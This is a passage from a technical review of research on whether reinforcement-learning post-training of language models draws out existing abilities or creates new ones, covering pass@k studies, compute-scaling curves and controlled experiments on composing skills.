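Yao and colleagues offer an explanation of why short runs might narrow a model's abilities and long ones widen them. They analyse a model that makes a single choice among several options. Before the software converts them into probabilities, the network's preferences are numbers called logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability. On average, one training step changes the logit of option *v* by

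η π(*v*) [(1 − π(*v*)) *Â*(*v*) − Σ π(*u*) *Â*(*u*)],

where η is the learning rate, π(*v*) is the option's current probability, *Â* is the credit, and the sum runs over all the other options *u*. If the credit is the reward minus the average reward, this simplifies to

η π(*v*) × (reward of *v* − average reward).

An option therefore gains quickly only if it does better than average and the model already chooses it often.

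Suppose a model has three methods it can try on a problem. It uses a common method 50% of the time, and that method works in half of its attempts. It uses a rare method 1% of the time, and that method always works. It uses a third method the remaining 49% of the time, and that method never works. The average success rate is 26%. Leaving out η, the common method's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 per step, while the rare method's rises by only 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074. Early training therefore makes the common method dominant, which Yao and colleagues call the exploitation stage.

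Later, the model might use the common method 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. The average success rate is now 50%, the same as the common method's, so that method's logit stops rising. The rare method still does better than average, so its logit rises by 0.005 per step. As the model uses it more, the average rises above 50% and the common method's logit starts to fall. A run that ended before this exploration stage would have made the model more reliable but less varied, while a longer run would have found the better method.

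The second stage requires the common method to fail some of the time. If it always works, the average reward approaches 1, and a rare method that also always works has no advantage over the average. In Yao and colleagues' toy simulation, the rare option has a higher reward than the common one. They acknowledge that real rewards are 0 or 1, but argue that other factors in the training algorithm create differences among correct answers. The rarer the better method is, the more slowly its logit rises. The logit would rise 10,000 times more slowly at a probability of one in a million than at one in a hundred, and no realistic run would reach the second stage.

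The theory is about training length, but the main experiments compare training rules. Yao and colleagues trained a Qwen maths model with 7 billion weights on 7,500 competition problems, using either standard GRPO or a version that updates the model only on attempts with below-average rewards. The overtraining study used a similar rule on problems where every rollout failed. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 was 46.7% for both the starting model and the GRPO model, and 66.7% for the model trained only on below-average attempts, a difference of six problems out of 30. The two trained models had almost the same pass@1, at 9.2% for GRPO and 9.5% for the other version.

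On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GRPO lowered pass@256 from 100% to 90.6%. 256 varied guesses at a question would almost certainly include the right answer, so this drop mainly shows that the GRPO model kept repeating the same wrong answers.

The overtraining study by Chen and colleagues counts against the proposed order of events, because new successes appeared early in training and losses increasingly offset them later. But the run may have ended before any second stage could begin. To confirm the proposed order, someone would need to measure pass@k throughout a much longer run, without changing the algorithm, and see it fall and then recover.

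### Sudden success after hundreds of steps

DELTA, a set of programming problems by Sun and colleagues, provides the clearest case of a training run that looked hopeless and then succeeded. Some of the problems are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a text language to describe the factories, so no model's pretraining data could have included it. The factories have two main kinds of component. One removes the first colour from a robot's tape and sends the robot along a path that depends on that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end of the tape. In one family of problems, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

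The starting model was an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. It failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, so its average success rate was very probably below 0.03%. Training used 742 other problems from the same family. Each training step used 48 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem.

The model learned nothing from a pass/fail reward, because practically every rollout failed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than one rollout in 10,000 passing every test. But the training had brought the model close enough to a solution to succeed occasionally. The team switched back to the pass/fail reward, and for about 450 steps the model still solved under 1% of the problems. Then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%, and the trained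 model solved the whole test set. Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for when a network suddenly starts to generalise after a long period without visible progress.

Anyone who stopped the second phase at step 400 would have concluded that reinforcement learning could not teach this task. The extra steps were necessary but not sufficient, since the pass/fail run without partial credit stayed at zero. The whole process took roughly 550 steps and 420,000 rollouts, slightly fewer rollouts than the 450-step run in which Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall, so training length can't explain why the two results differ. The choice of task and the partial credit are more likely reasons.

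Two changes made the jump happen earlier. One was to save successful attempts and add up to three of them to the rollouts when the same problem came up again. The other was to show the model which tests it had failed and let it continue. However, reusing old successes slowed the final improvement, and adding feedback made training less stable.

Partial credit did not always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the model scored slightly better on individual tests but never produced a complete solution. Sun and colleagues don't report a much longer run on these problems, so it isn't clear whether the model had reached a limit or would have improved suddenly with more training.

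A second experiment tested how far such learning carries over to new problems. The same model learned to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. During 300 training steps with a pass/fail reward, its success rate on the training problems stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to 70%. The model then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, such as a rotating box that also moves, up from almost none before training. It solved fewer than 10% of the hardest versions of the practised skills, and still failed nearly all problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever.

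The Manufactoria result looks like a capability gain, because the starting model failed within a stated budget. But recognising a sequence in a stream of symbols is a textbook exercise about finite-state machines, which are simple abstract computers. Pretraining probably covered such exercises, so the model may have learned mainly to express a method it already knew in a new language. Sun and colleagues argue, however, that the limited set of components calls for different strategies from ordinary programming.

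They also suggest that large mixed datasets hide jumps of this kind. In the 450 steps before the jump, each training problem came up about 29 times. If the same 742 problems were part of a set of 50,000, a run with the same batch size would need about 30,000 steps to use each of them as often. This is one of the better arguments for very long runs, though a developer could avoid the extra steps by training on the hard family separately.

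### A curve for the return on computing power

A jump is hard to predict, but average scores over many problems can be much smoother. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how such scores grow with compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 53,000 maths problems. It had already learned to imitate worked reasoning, so it was not a base model in the strict sense. Every 100 steps, the team tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They described the results with the formula

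*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R* is the score after an amount of compute *C*, *R*₀ is the score before training, and *A* is the ceiling that the score approaches. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model's score starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with *B* = 1 and *C*mid = 10,000 GPU-hours. The model then scores 0.40 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.56 after 100,000 and 0.596 after a million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 0.16 to the score, while the second adds less than 0.04 and takes ten times as many additional GPU-hours.

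The table compares this model with two hypothetical alternatives. One learns twice as fast, with *C*mid at 5,000. The other learns half as fast, with *C*mid at 20,000, but has a ceiling of 0.70.

| GPU-hours | Original | Faster | Slower, higher ceiling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.596 | 0.598 | 0.69 |

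A training recipe with a higher performance limit can look worse than the alternatives in a short experiment. Khatri and colleagues found cases of this, including large batches, which improve performance slowly at first but reach higher performance in the end.

The longest run lasted 7,400 steps and used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run, with a ceiling of 0.645, correctly predicted the rest. An ordinary power law fitted to the same half predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Only the length of training changed within this run, and the returns clearly diminished. But 7,400 steps is only about 7% of the 100,000 steps that counted as a large amount of RL in the earlier example, so we can't be sure that nothing new would happen later.

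Other choices changed the ceiling itself:

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the network's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer formulas for turning credit into weight updates | Higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| A larger model | Higher ceiling |
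| Less idle time between generating rollouts and training on them | Speed |
| Different ways of scaling the credit | Little difference |
| 8 to 32 rollouts per problem, with the total batch fixed | Little difference |

At the lower precision, small rounding differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that updates the weights limited the model's performance. According to the fitted curve, more training at that precision would never have raised the score above 0.52. A plateau can therefore result from an engineering problem rather than a limit on what the model can learn.

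Khatri and colleagues list the choice of training problems among the factors that mainly affect speed, but in their own results, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also raised the fitted ceiling. The effects of different choices also overlap. When the team reversed one choice at a time in their final recipe, most versions had a similar ceiling. Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that differed by up to about 0.02, so smaller differences mean little.

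Model size mattered more than the length of training. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, outperformed the 8-billion-weight model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This favours the commenter's view, since a better starting model needed less reinforcement learning to reach the same score.

The ceiling applies to the average success rate on problems similar to those in training. It is not a limit on pass@k, and it doesn't measure whether the model learned to solve anything new.

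### Does the curve have to flatten?

Cheng and colleagues compared this formula with a simpler one,

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + *b* ln(*C*/*C*ref),

in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. *C*ref is the compute at which the fitted line crosses the starting score. This log-linear formula has no ceiling, so it can't hold forever, because a score can't exceed 100%. It could still describe training over the range that developers can afford.

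A log-linear formula and a formula with a ceiling were each fitted to the first 200 steps of two runs, one trained only on maths and the other on maths and programming problems. Both formulas fitted those steps well. The runs were then extended to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the extra 150 steps, the maths run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the mixed run flattened as the formula with a ceiling predicted.

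The two formulas can give very different predictions for longer runs. For the maths run on the 2024 AIME, the log-linear fit adds about 5.4 points each time the number of steps doubles. It predicts a score of about 38% at 350 steps and about 52% at 2,000 steps, while the formula with a ceiling predicts 36% and about 38%. A test with 30 problems can barely distinguish between them after an extension of 150 steps, but someone planning a run ten times as long would need to know which is right.

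The estimated ceilings are also unreliable. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the fitted ceiling is 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with it measured in training steps. For the maths run on the same test, the best fit puts the ceiling at 100% but the halfway point at more than a million GPU-hours, which means the data show no ceiling.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, both formulas approximate training well over a limited range. In their model, training only changes how often the network picks each of a fixed set of strategies. A smoothly rising score can therefore come from elicitation alone, so it is not evidence that a network is learning new strategies, however long the rise continues.

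Khatri and colleagues followed their main run for about 20 times as many steps, so their evidence for a ceiling is stronger. But they tested on problems like those in training, whereas Cheng and colleagues also used tests from other fields, where predictions were less reliable. Neither result rules out a sudden jump on a small group of hard problems, since improvement on 1% of the problems would raise the average by at most one percentage point.

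### Choosing problems and giving hints

Training longer on problems that a model always solves or always fails adds little, so developers can also change what it practises. In the Manufactoria experiments, Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with a sequence of easier problem families. After some basic exercises, one version of the model practised recognising patterns in the tape, and it then learned the target family almost perfectly. Another version practised treating the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. Those exercises were about as difficult, but that version never got far on the target family. The model benefited from practising problems with a structure similar to the target family's, so this approach depends on someone knowing which problems those are.

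A teacher can help when no suitable easier problems exist. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, most of which had already received some post-training. They sampled 256 attempts at every training problem, three times over, to find how many each model needed before its first success. They then selected 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, ten that usually took somewhat more than 32 attempts and ten that took just over 256.

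A stronger model wrote solutions to these 20 problems, and the student learned to imitate them. The team then trained the student with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include some it could now solve occasionally. They repeated this cycle three times. Averaged over the five models and three maths tests, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

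The teacher's solutions covered only about 60 problems, too few to contain much mathematics. The prompt also asked the teacher to reflect on its work and explore several approaches, so the students may have learned mainly to search more widely, using knowledge they already had. If so, the gain came largely from better elicitation, even though it appeared at 256 attempts. Cai and colleagues changed the choice of problems and added the teacher at the same time, so the contribution of each is uncertain. A useful control would give the students 60 equally careful solutions to easy problems. If pass@256 rose just as much, the style of the solutions would be responsible rather than their content.

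Hints of this kind could greatly shorten the time to a first success, but there is no teacher to write them for problems that no person or model has solved. For those problems, developers have to rely on partial credit, related problems or a very large number of attempts.

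## Experiments that control what the model knew beforehand

Sun and colleagues could be sure that their model had never seen a program in their new language, but it may have been trained on the ideas behind one. They used a Qwen model, and Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Echo Chamber* that Alibaba has not disclosed the synthetic maths and code in Qwen's pretraining data. Most of the studies above also started from Qwen models and share this problem. Other researchers avoid it by training a model from scratch on data they chose, or by teaching an existing model newly invented skills.

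### Choosing one style from a known mixture

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 150 million and one billion weights from scratch. They pretrained them on general mathematical text and code, plus up to three collections of worked problems whose solutions larger language models had written. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are short programs, each collection with its own recognisable layout, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary English. The researchers could therefore tell from an answer's layout which collection the model was imitating.

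They then trained the models on GSM8K's school word problems with PPO, a close relative of GRPO, and rewarded only correct final answers. One of the smaller models, which had been trained on all three collections, at first wrote solutions in a mixture of styles. Within one pass through the training problems, it was writing almost nothing but TinyGSM-style programs, and the largest rise in pass@1 came at the same time. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some solutions in English and reached a similar pass@1, and its pass@64 did not fall.

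This is close to what the commenter predicted, since a short period of training picked out one of the writers the model could already imitate, but it did not always pick the best one. In one mixture, 62% of the model's initial answers followed OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% followed TinyGSM, yet training settled on TinyGSM and accuracy rose. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares hardly changed, but training settled on OpenMathInstruct1, the less accurate style, and the model ended up worse than the first model. The billion-weight model moved to English solutions, which had been its rarest style and less accurate than its TinyGSM programs, but it still finished ahead of the smaller model with the same pretraining data.

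Selection does not explain all of the improvement, because a model pretrained only on TinyGSM also improved, although it had only one style to select from. Training on school problems also helped the billion-weight models with harder competition problems from MATH500. The three that had seen OpenMathInstruct2, which includes problems modelled on MATH, improved from about 34% to 44% with one attempt per problem. A model whose only worked problems came from TinyGSM went from 4.8% to 9.6%. However, when Zhao and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers from each of the three stronger models before this training, the models already scored 46–51%, so their improvement looks like elicitation.

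### Composing functions the model already knows

Choosing among styles requires no new skill. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can create a skill by combining old ones. They invented functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses the task, lists 24 of the functions.

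A blogger's summary with the same title, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), describes the two stages of training. In the first, the model saw each function's definition and learned to predict its output through rejection fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to imitate its own correct attempts. In the second, the model no longer saw the definitions and had to remember what each function did. A Level 1 problem uses one function, a Level 2 problem applies a second function to the output of the first, and so on. If func_16 reversed a string and func_2 repeated it three times, a Level 2 problem might turn "abc" into "cba" and then "cbacbacba".

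Reinforcement learning on Level 1 problems alone did not teach the model to nest functions. When the training included Level 2 problems, the model also became much better at levels it had never trained on. As a control, the team trained a model on nested problems with rejection fine-tuning instead, and it did not generalise to deeper ones. The improvement therefore depended on the training method as well as the problems. The data page, Hugging Face's *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, lists 500,000 training problems at each of the two levels and a test set labelled Level 8.

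Practice at composing functions also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had practised nesting string functions, and had learned only the basic skills for Countdown, did much better at the puzzle than models that had not practised nesting. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself and found that the order of learning depended on the structure of the expression. The models mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeper, lopsided ones, and had lasting trouble with forms like a + (b × (c − d)), where the nesting is on the right.

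At Level 1, and to a lesser extent at Level 2, the starting model caught up with the trained one when given more attempts, much as in the maths tests by Yue and colleagues. From Level 3 upwards, the trained model kept a large lead even with many attempts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that pass@k tests miss new skills when they use tasks the base model already does well.

Two objections remain. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) note in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that the starting model was a large pretrained one, so reinforcement learning may have amplified ways of composing functions that pretraining already supported. For instance, the model may have learned them from computer code, which is full of nested function calls. The gain may also be elicitation, as in the 50-step example earlier, because a program could pass the starting model one function at a time.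 If the model gets each function right 95% of the time, it would solve about 66% of Level 8 problems this way.

Other groups have had less success. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed when a problem needed two of them together. That agrees with the Level 1 result. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile. Its models did not improve from training on chains of three to five subproblems unless they had seen two-part chains beforehand. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning on strings with four nested functions stayed below 3% accuracy after 80 million tokens. A warm-up on worked compositions brought the models to 40–48%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 50–61%, with half as many tokens in total.

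The depth of the training problems could explain much of this disagreement. Suppose a model correctly passes a result from one function to the next once in 50 attempts. It will solve a two-function problem at that same rate, which is enough to learn from. A four-function problem requires three such passes, so the model will solve it once in 125,000 attempts.

### Two operations and a handful of successes

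Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reduced the question to two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and an attempt earned a reward only if every intermediate string was correct.

Qu used two Qwen models and Google's Gemma-3-1B, all with between one and two billion weights. One version of each learned F and G from separate examples but never saw them combined. Other versions then saw 100 or 300 worked combinations as well. Before reinforcement learning, all of these versions performed each operation perfectly on its own. Qu gave every version the same 150 GRPO updates, repeated the training with three random seeds, and tested the models on 150 new problems with 64 attempts at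 each. These are the results, in percent:

| Model | Worked combinations | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 | 31.1 | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2 | 86.8 | 53.3 | 97.1 |
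| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 47.6 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 | 97.9 | 63.3 | 99.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 99.8 |

Without worked combinations, both Qwen models stayed at zero, even though they could carry out both operations perfectly. Gemma also started at zero but rose to 47.6%. Looking for a reason, Qu found in Gemma's training logs that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before training began. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, all 9,600 attempts in the test on new problems would fail about 64% of the time. A pass@64 of zero therefore didn't mean that reinforcement learning had no existing ability to build on.

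Gemma's average may hide large differences between runs. Its pass@64 after training was barely higher than its pass@1, so either Gemma solved half the problems almost every time and the rest almost never, or some of the three runs succeeded and others failed.

A longer run might have worked for the two Qwen models, but we can't tell how long it would need to be. No successes in 9,600 attempts is compatible with a true rate of one in 3,200, and also with a rate so low that no feasible run would find a solution. After a hundred worked examples, Qwen3-1.7B already found some solutions, and it rose from 6.4% to 45.2% in the same 150 updates. Its pass@64 more than doubled. After 300 examples it started at 75.1%, and most of the remaining gain was in pass@1, as we would expect from elicitation.

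Qu also trained versions that had learned only F. Their success rate stayed at zero when they were shown no worked combinations or only 100. After 300, they succeeded in 0.1–0.5% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 17% and 40%. Before reinforcement learning, these models still failed nearly every test of G by itself. They had learned to use G only as part of a longer solution, so testing the skills separately would have underestimated them.

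### Problems slightly beyond pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled difficulty more finely, by varying the number of arithmetic operations in generated word problems about settings such as zoos and schools. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then used GRPO to train copies of it, each on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges (7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations). They counted a test solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out the lucky guesses that complicate the AIME results.

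On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the model trained on. The base model could occasionally solve problems with 11–14 operations. Training on these raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15–20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. Pass@128 on these longer problems did not improve when the training problems were too easy or too far beyond the base model's range.

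The team therefore recommends training on problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves in several, and periodically rechecking which problems qualify, because harder ones will start to qualify as the model improves. But each run in the experiment used a single fixed range of difficulty, so we don't know how many times the process could repeat before it stalled.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only on the simplest, two-operation problems in a second setting. They varied the second setting's share of pretraining, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of all lengths, drawn equally from both settings. The models did not learn to solve longer problems in the second setting when it made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but at 1% they generalised even to problems with 20 operations.

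This is good evidence that reinforcement learning needs some prior exposure, but the 1% threshold may not apply to larger models, because the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. Here, 1% of the pretraining set is about 100 million tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, even 0.1% is 10 billion, as much text as this model saw in total.

The team also divided a fixed amount of compute between reinforcement learning and further next-token training on problems near the model's limit. Using both beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. At least for this model, some of the compute used for reinforcement learning would have improved results more if it had gone to next-token training.

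### Shortcuts that appeared late in training

In these experiments, harder problems need more steps of the same kind. Abdulsalam and colleagues studied whether a model would find ways to merge steps and write shorter solutions. They used an artificial grammar with 20 letters, where each letter can expand into certain strings. In one example, *a* expands to *qs*, *q* to *nd* and *s* to *iq*, so *a* can become *ndiq*. The model is given *ndiq* and has to work back to *a* by reversing one expansion at a time: *ndiq* → *qiq* → *qs* → *a*.

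A small model was pretrained on random sequences of single expansions and contractions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for a properly formatted solution that ended in the right letter, even if some steps broke the rules. The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one contraction at a time. It could save space by merging two successive contractions, such as *qiq* → *a*, or by making two independent ones at once, such as *ndiq* → *qs*, but pretraining had included neither shortcut.

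The researchers tested the base model on 16 problems at each of five difficulty levels. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 10 problems at the easiest level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third, and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

The shortcuts took a long time to appear. For roughly the first 5,000 iterations, the model mainly got better at single contractions. Merged successive contractions then began to spread and overtook single ones at about iteration 12,500. Simultaneous contractions became common even later. A run stopped at iteration 5,000 would have shown only elicitation. This result supports the defender more than the other controlled experiments do, but each problem had only four rollouts per iteration. With more rollouts, the model might have reached the same point in fewer steps.

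Rejection fine-tuning raised scores faster at first, but then levelled off. It produced plenty of shortcuts, most of them against the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by looking at what happens to a particular kind of step under GRPO. Suppose *n* of the *G* rollouts on a problem succeed, and the step appears in *k*₊ of the successful rollouts and *k*₋ of the failed ones. Training makes the step more common if

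*k*₊/*n* − *k*₋/(*G* − *n*)

is positive, and less common if it is negative. If two of four rollouts succeed and an illegal shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the result is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning ignores the failures and trains the model to copy the successful rollout, including its illegal step.

Pretraining affected whether shortcuts appeared. Models that had rarely seen several contractions in a row never came to rely on them. The team then gave one such model a higher overall share of contractions without making long runs more common. It did no better, so practice with consecutive contractions mattered more than the number of individual examples.

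A similar experiment with Qwen3-4B used simplified logic circuits. The team first taught the model to remove one logic gate at a time, using invented symbols so that it couldn't rely on the gates' usual names. With a limit of 128 tokens, the model then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but few that required shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required, in 7 of the 9 circuits where that shortcut applied. It never used a differently structured shortcut, which simplifies "(X and Y) or X" to "X", in any of the 11 circuits where it would have helped.

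The token limit makes these gains hard to interpret. The starting Qwen model was nearly perfect when a step-by-step solution fit within the limit, so it might have solved many of the harder circuits with a higher limit. In both experiments, reinforcement learning produced a new, shorter procedure, but a shorter procedure can solve more problems under a tight limit even if the model could already have solved them with more tokens.

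### Reinforcement learning before pretraining is complete

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical, and saved copies during pretraining. They trained some copies directly with GRPO. They trained others first with supervised fine-tuning (next-token training on worked solutions) and then with GRPO on the same questions.

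Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pretraining, even without supervised fine-tuning first. A copy of the model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens improved from about 2% to 18% on GSM8K with one attempt per problem. From 10 billion tokens onwards, skipping fine-tuning worked as well as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Before that point, runs with some random seeds failed to improve, and the published scores come from the successful runs.

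Direct reinforcement learning raised pass@32 as well as pass@1. In the usual sequence, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@32 substantially and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves, and that the narrowing in earlier studies comes from the supervised stage before it. But from 10 billion tokens onwards, both routes ended at a similar pass@32. They differed mainly in which stage produced the gain, so the same final model can appear to solve a wider or narrower range of problems depending on which earlier model it is compared with.

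This also doesn't account for every earlier result. Yue and colleagues applied GRPO directly to a Qwen base model and still saw pass@256 fall. Qwen's pretraining data may have contained so many worked solutions that it had much the same effect as supervised fine-tuning. The models in *Echo Chamber* fit that explanation, because their pretraining included solutions modelled on GSM8K and their pass@64 fell too. Alternatively, Bansal and colleagues may have stopped too soon, at 32 attempts. Some of the curves in the earlier maths tests crossed only after hundreds.

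Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on competition problems from MATH. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining greatly increased the gains from reinforcement learning. A model four times as large scored higher before and after reinforcement learning but did not gain more from it. Supervised fine-tuning beat direct reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32 when it used all of the available solutions to each GSM8K-style question, about 23 on average.

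These were fairly long runs by the defender's measure. Bansal and colleagues continued training until scores stopped improving, and their settings for GSM8K allow ten passes through roughly 80,000 problems, which is about 1,560 steps and 26 million rollouts. Pretraining took about 24,000 steps in total, so a full run of reinforcement learning was about 6.5% as long. The copy that had seen 4 billion tokens had been pretrained for only about 1,900 steps, so its two stages were almost equally long. Early success therefore doesn't mean that a small amount of reinforcement learning was enough.

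### From composed skills to superhuman ability

The zoo-and-school model was pretrained on problems of up to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning helped it with problems of up to 20. A language model might surpass people in a similar way, without a new basic skill, by using familiar steps to follow an argument much longer than any in its training data. But the researchers chose the 10-operation limit, and it had nothing to do with human ability. A short program can solve all of these arithmetic problems, and the experiments don't compare the models with human experts.

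Solving an unsolved problem also requires finding the right steps. In the string experiments, the question gives the functions to apply and their order. Qu's two operations allow only 22 sequences of the required lengths. By contrast, a mathematician who knows 1,000 techniques and needs ten of them in the right order has 10^30 sequences to choose from. Countdown and the letter grammar require only a very small search.

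Some superhuman work might depend on a basic skill that nobody in the data has, and the controlled experiments give little reason to expect reinforcement learning to teach it. Models that had learned only F kept scoring zero until they saw examples containing G, and the word-problem model did not learn to solve problems in a setting absent from its pretraining.

Larger models may be more likely to find a first success, because they know more methods and make fewer careless mistakes. The small experiments can't show how much more likely, or how many training steps that would save. Gemma and the two Qwen models were similar in size and had the same lessons in F and G, but only Gemma began with enough rare successes for 150 updates to make a difference.

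## Tests for telling hidden ability from new ability

In the string experiments, Qu found that Gemma could fail every test attempt before reinforcement learning and still have enough rare successes on the training problems to learn from. Anyone who claims an ability is new therefore has to say how hard they looked for it beforehand and by what methods.

### A definition that depends on the budget

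*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as "the set of behaviors that a model can practically produce under finite budgets". The budgets cover sampling, search, optimisation and how far the model may move from its starting point. The set also depends on the sampling settings and on how researchers judge success. Training counts as capability elicitation if it only makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and as capability creation if it changes the set so that the model can produce behaviours previously out of reach. The paper offers no single way to measure this set and contains no experiments.

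They borrow the idea of free energy from physics, treating high reward as low energy and using the KL penalty in place of entropy. This gives the same best policy as the earlier KL calculation. Under that policy, a rare answer becomes more probable than a common one when its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the natural logarithm of the common answer's starting probability divided by the rare one's. If the right answer earns 1 more unit of reward than a wrong answer that starts out 10,000 times as probable, β has to be below about 0.11. A small change in β can therefore make a score jump even though the model is only reweighting answers it could already give.

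Li and Liu describe some abilities as being behind "barriers", meaning that the model must get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps to succeed. They say that crossing a barrier takes search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools, and they consider this closer to creation. Under the definitions used here, it would count as elicitation if the base model could succeed with the same search, as it did with the step checker in the 50-step example. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call the result creation or elicitation.

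If a test for hidden ability allows reinforcement learning of any length as a way of drawing that ability out, then everything reinforcement learning achieves counts as elicitation. A useful test therefore has to allow much less tuning than the run it is testing. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) build such limits into a measure called reachability, the highest average performance that any of a fixed list of training procedures can reach from a given model within a budget *B*. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes instead to measure how many bits of information training stores in the weights about the task, on the view that teaching a new ability requires passing a higher and more predictable information threshold than eliciting an old one.

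### Better answers from the same weights

If a base model can match its reward-trained version with no change to its weights, the training added little beyond reliability. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get a base model to do this through power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α, set to 4, so that answers that were already likely become much more likely.

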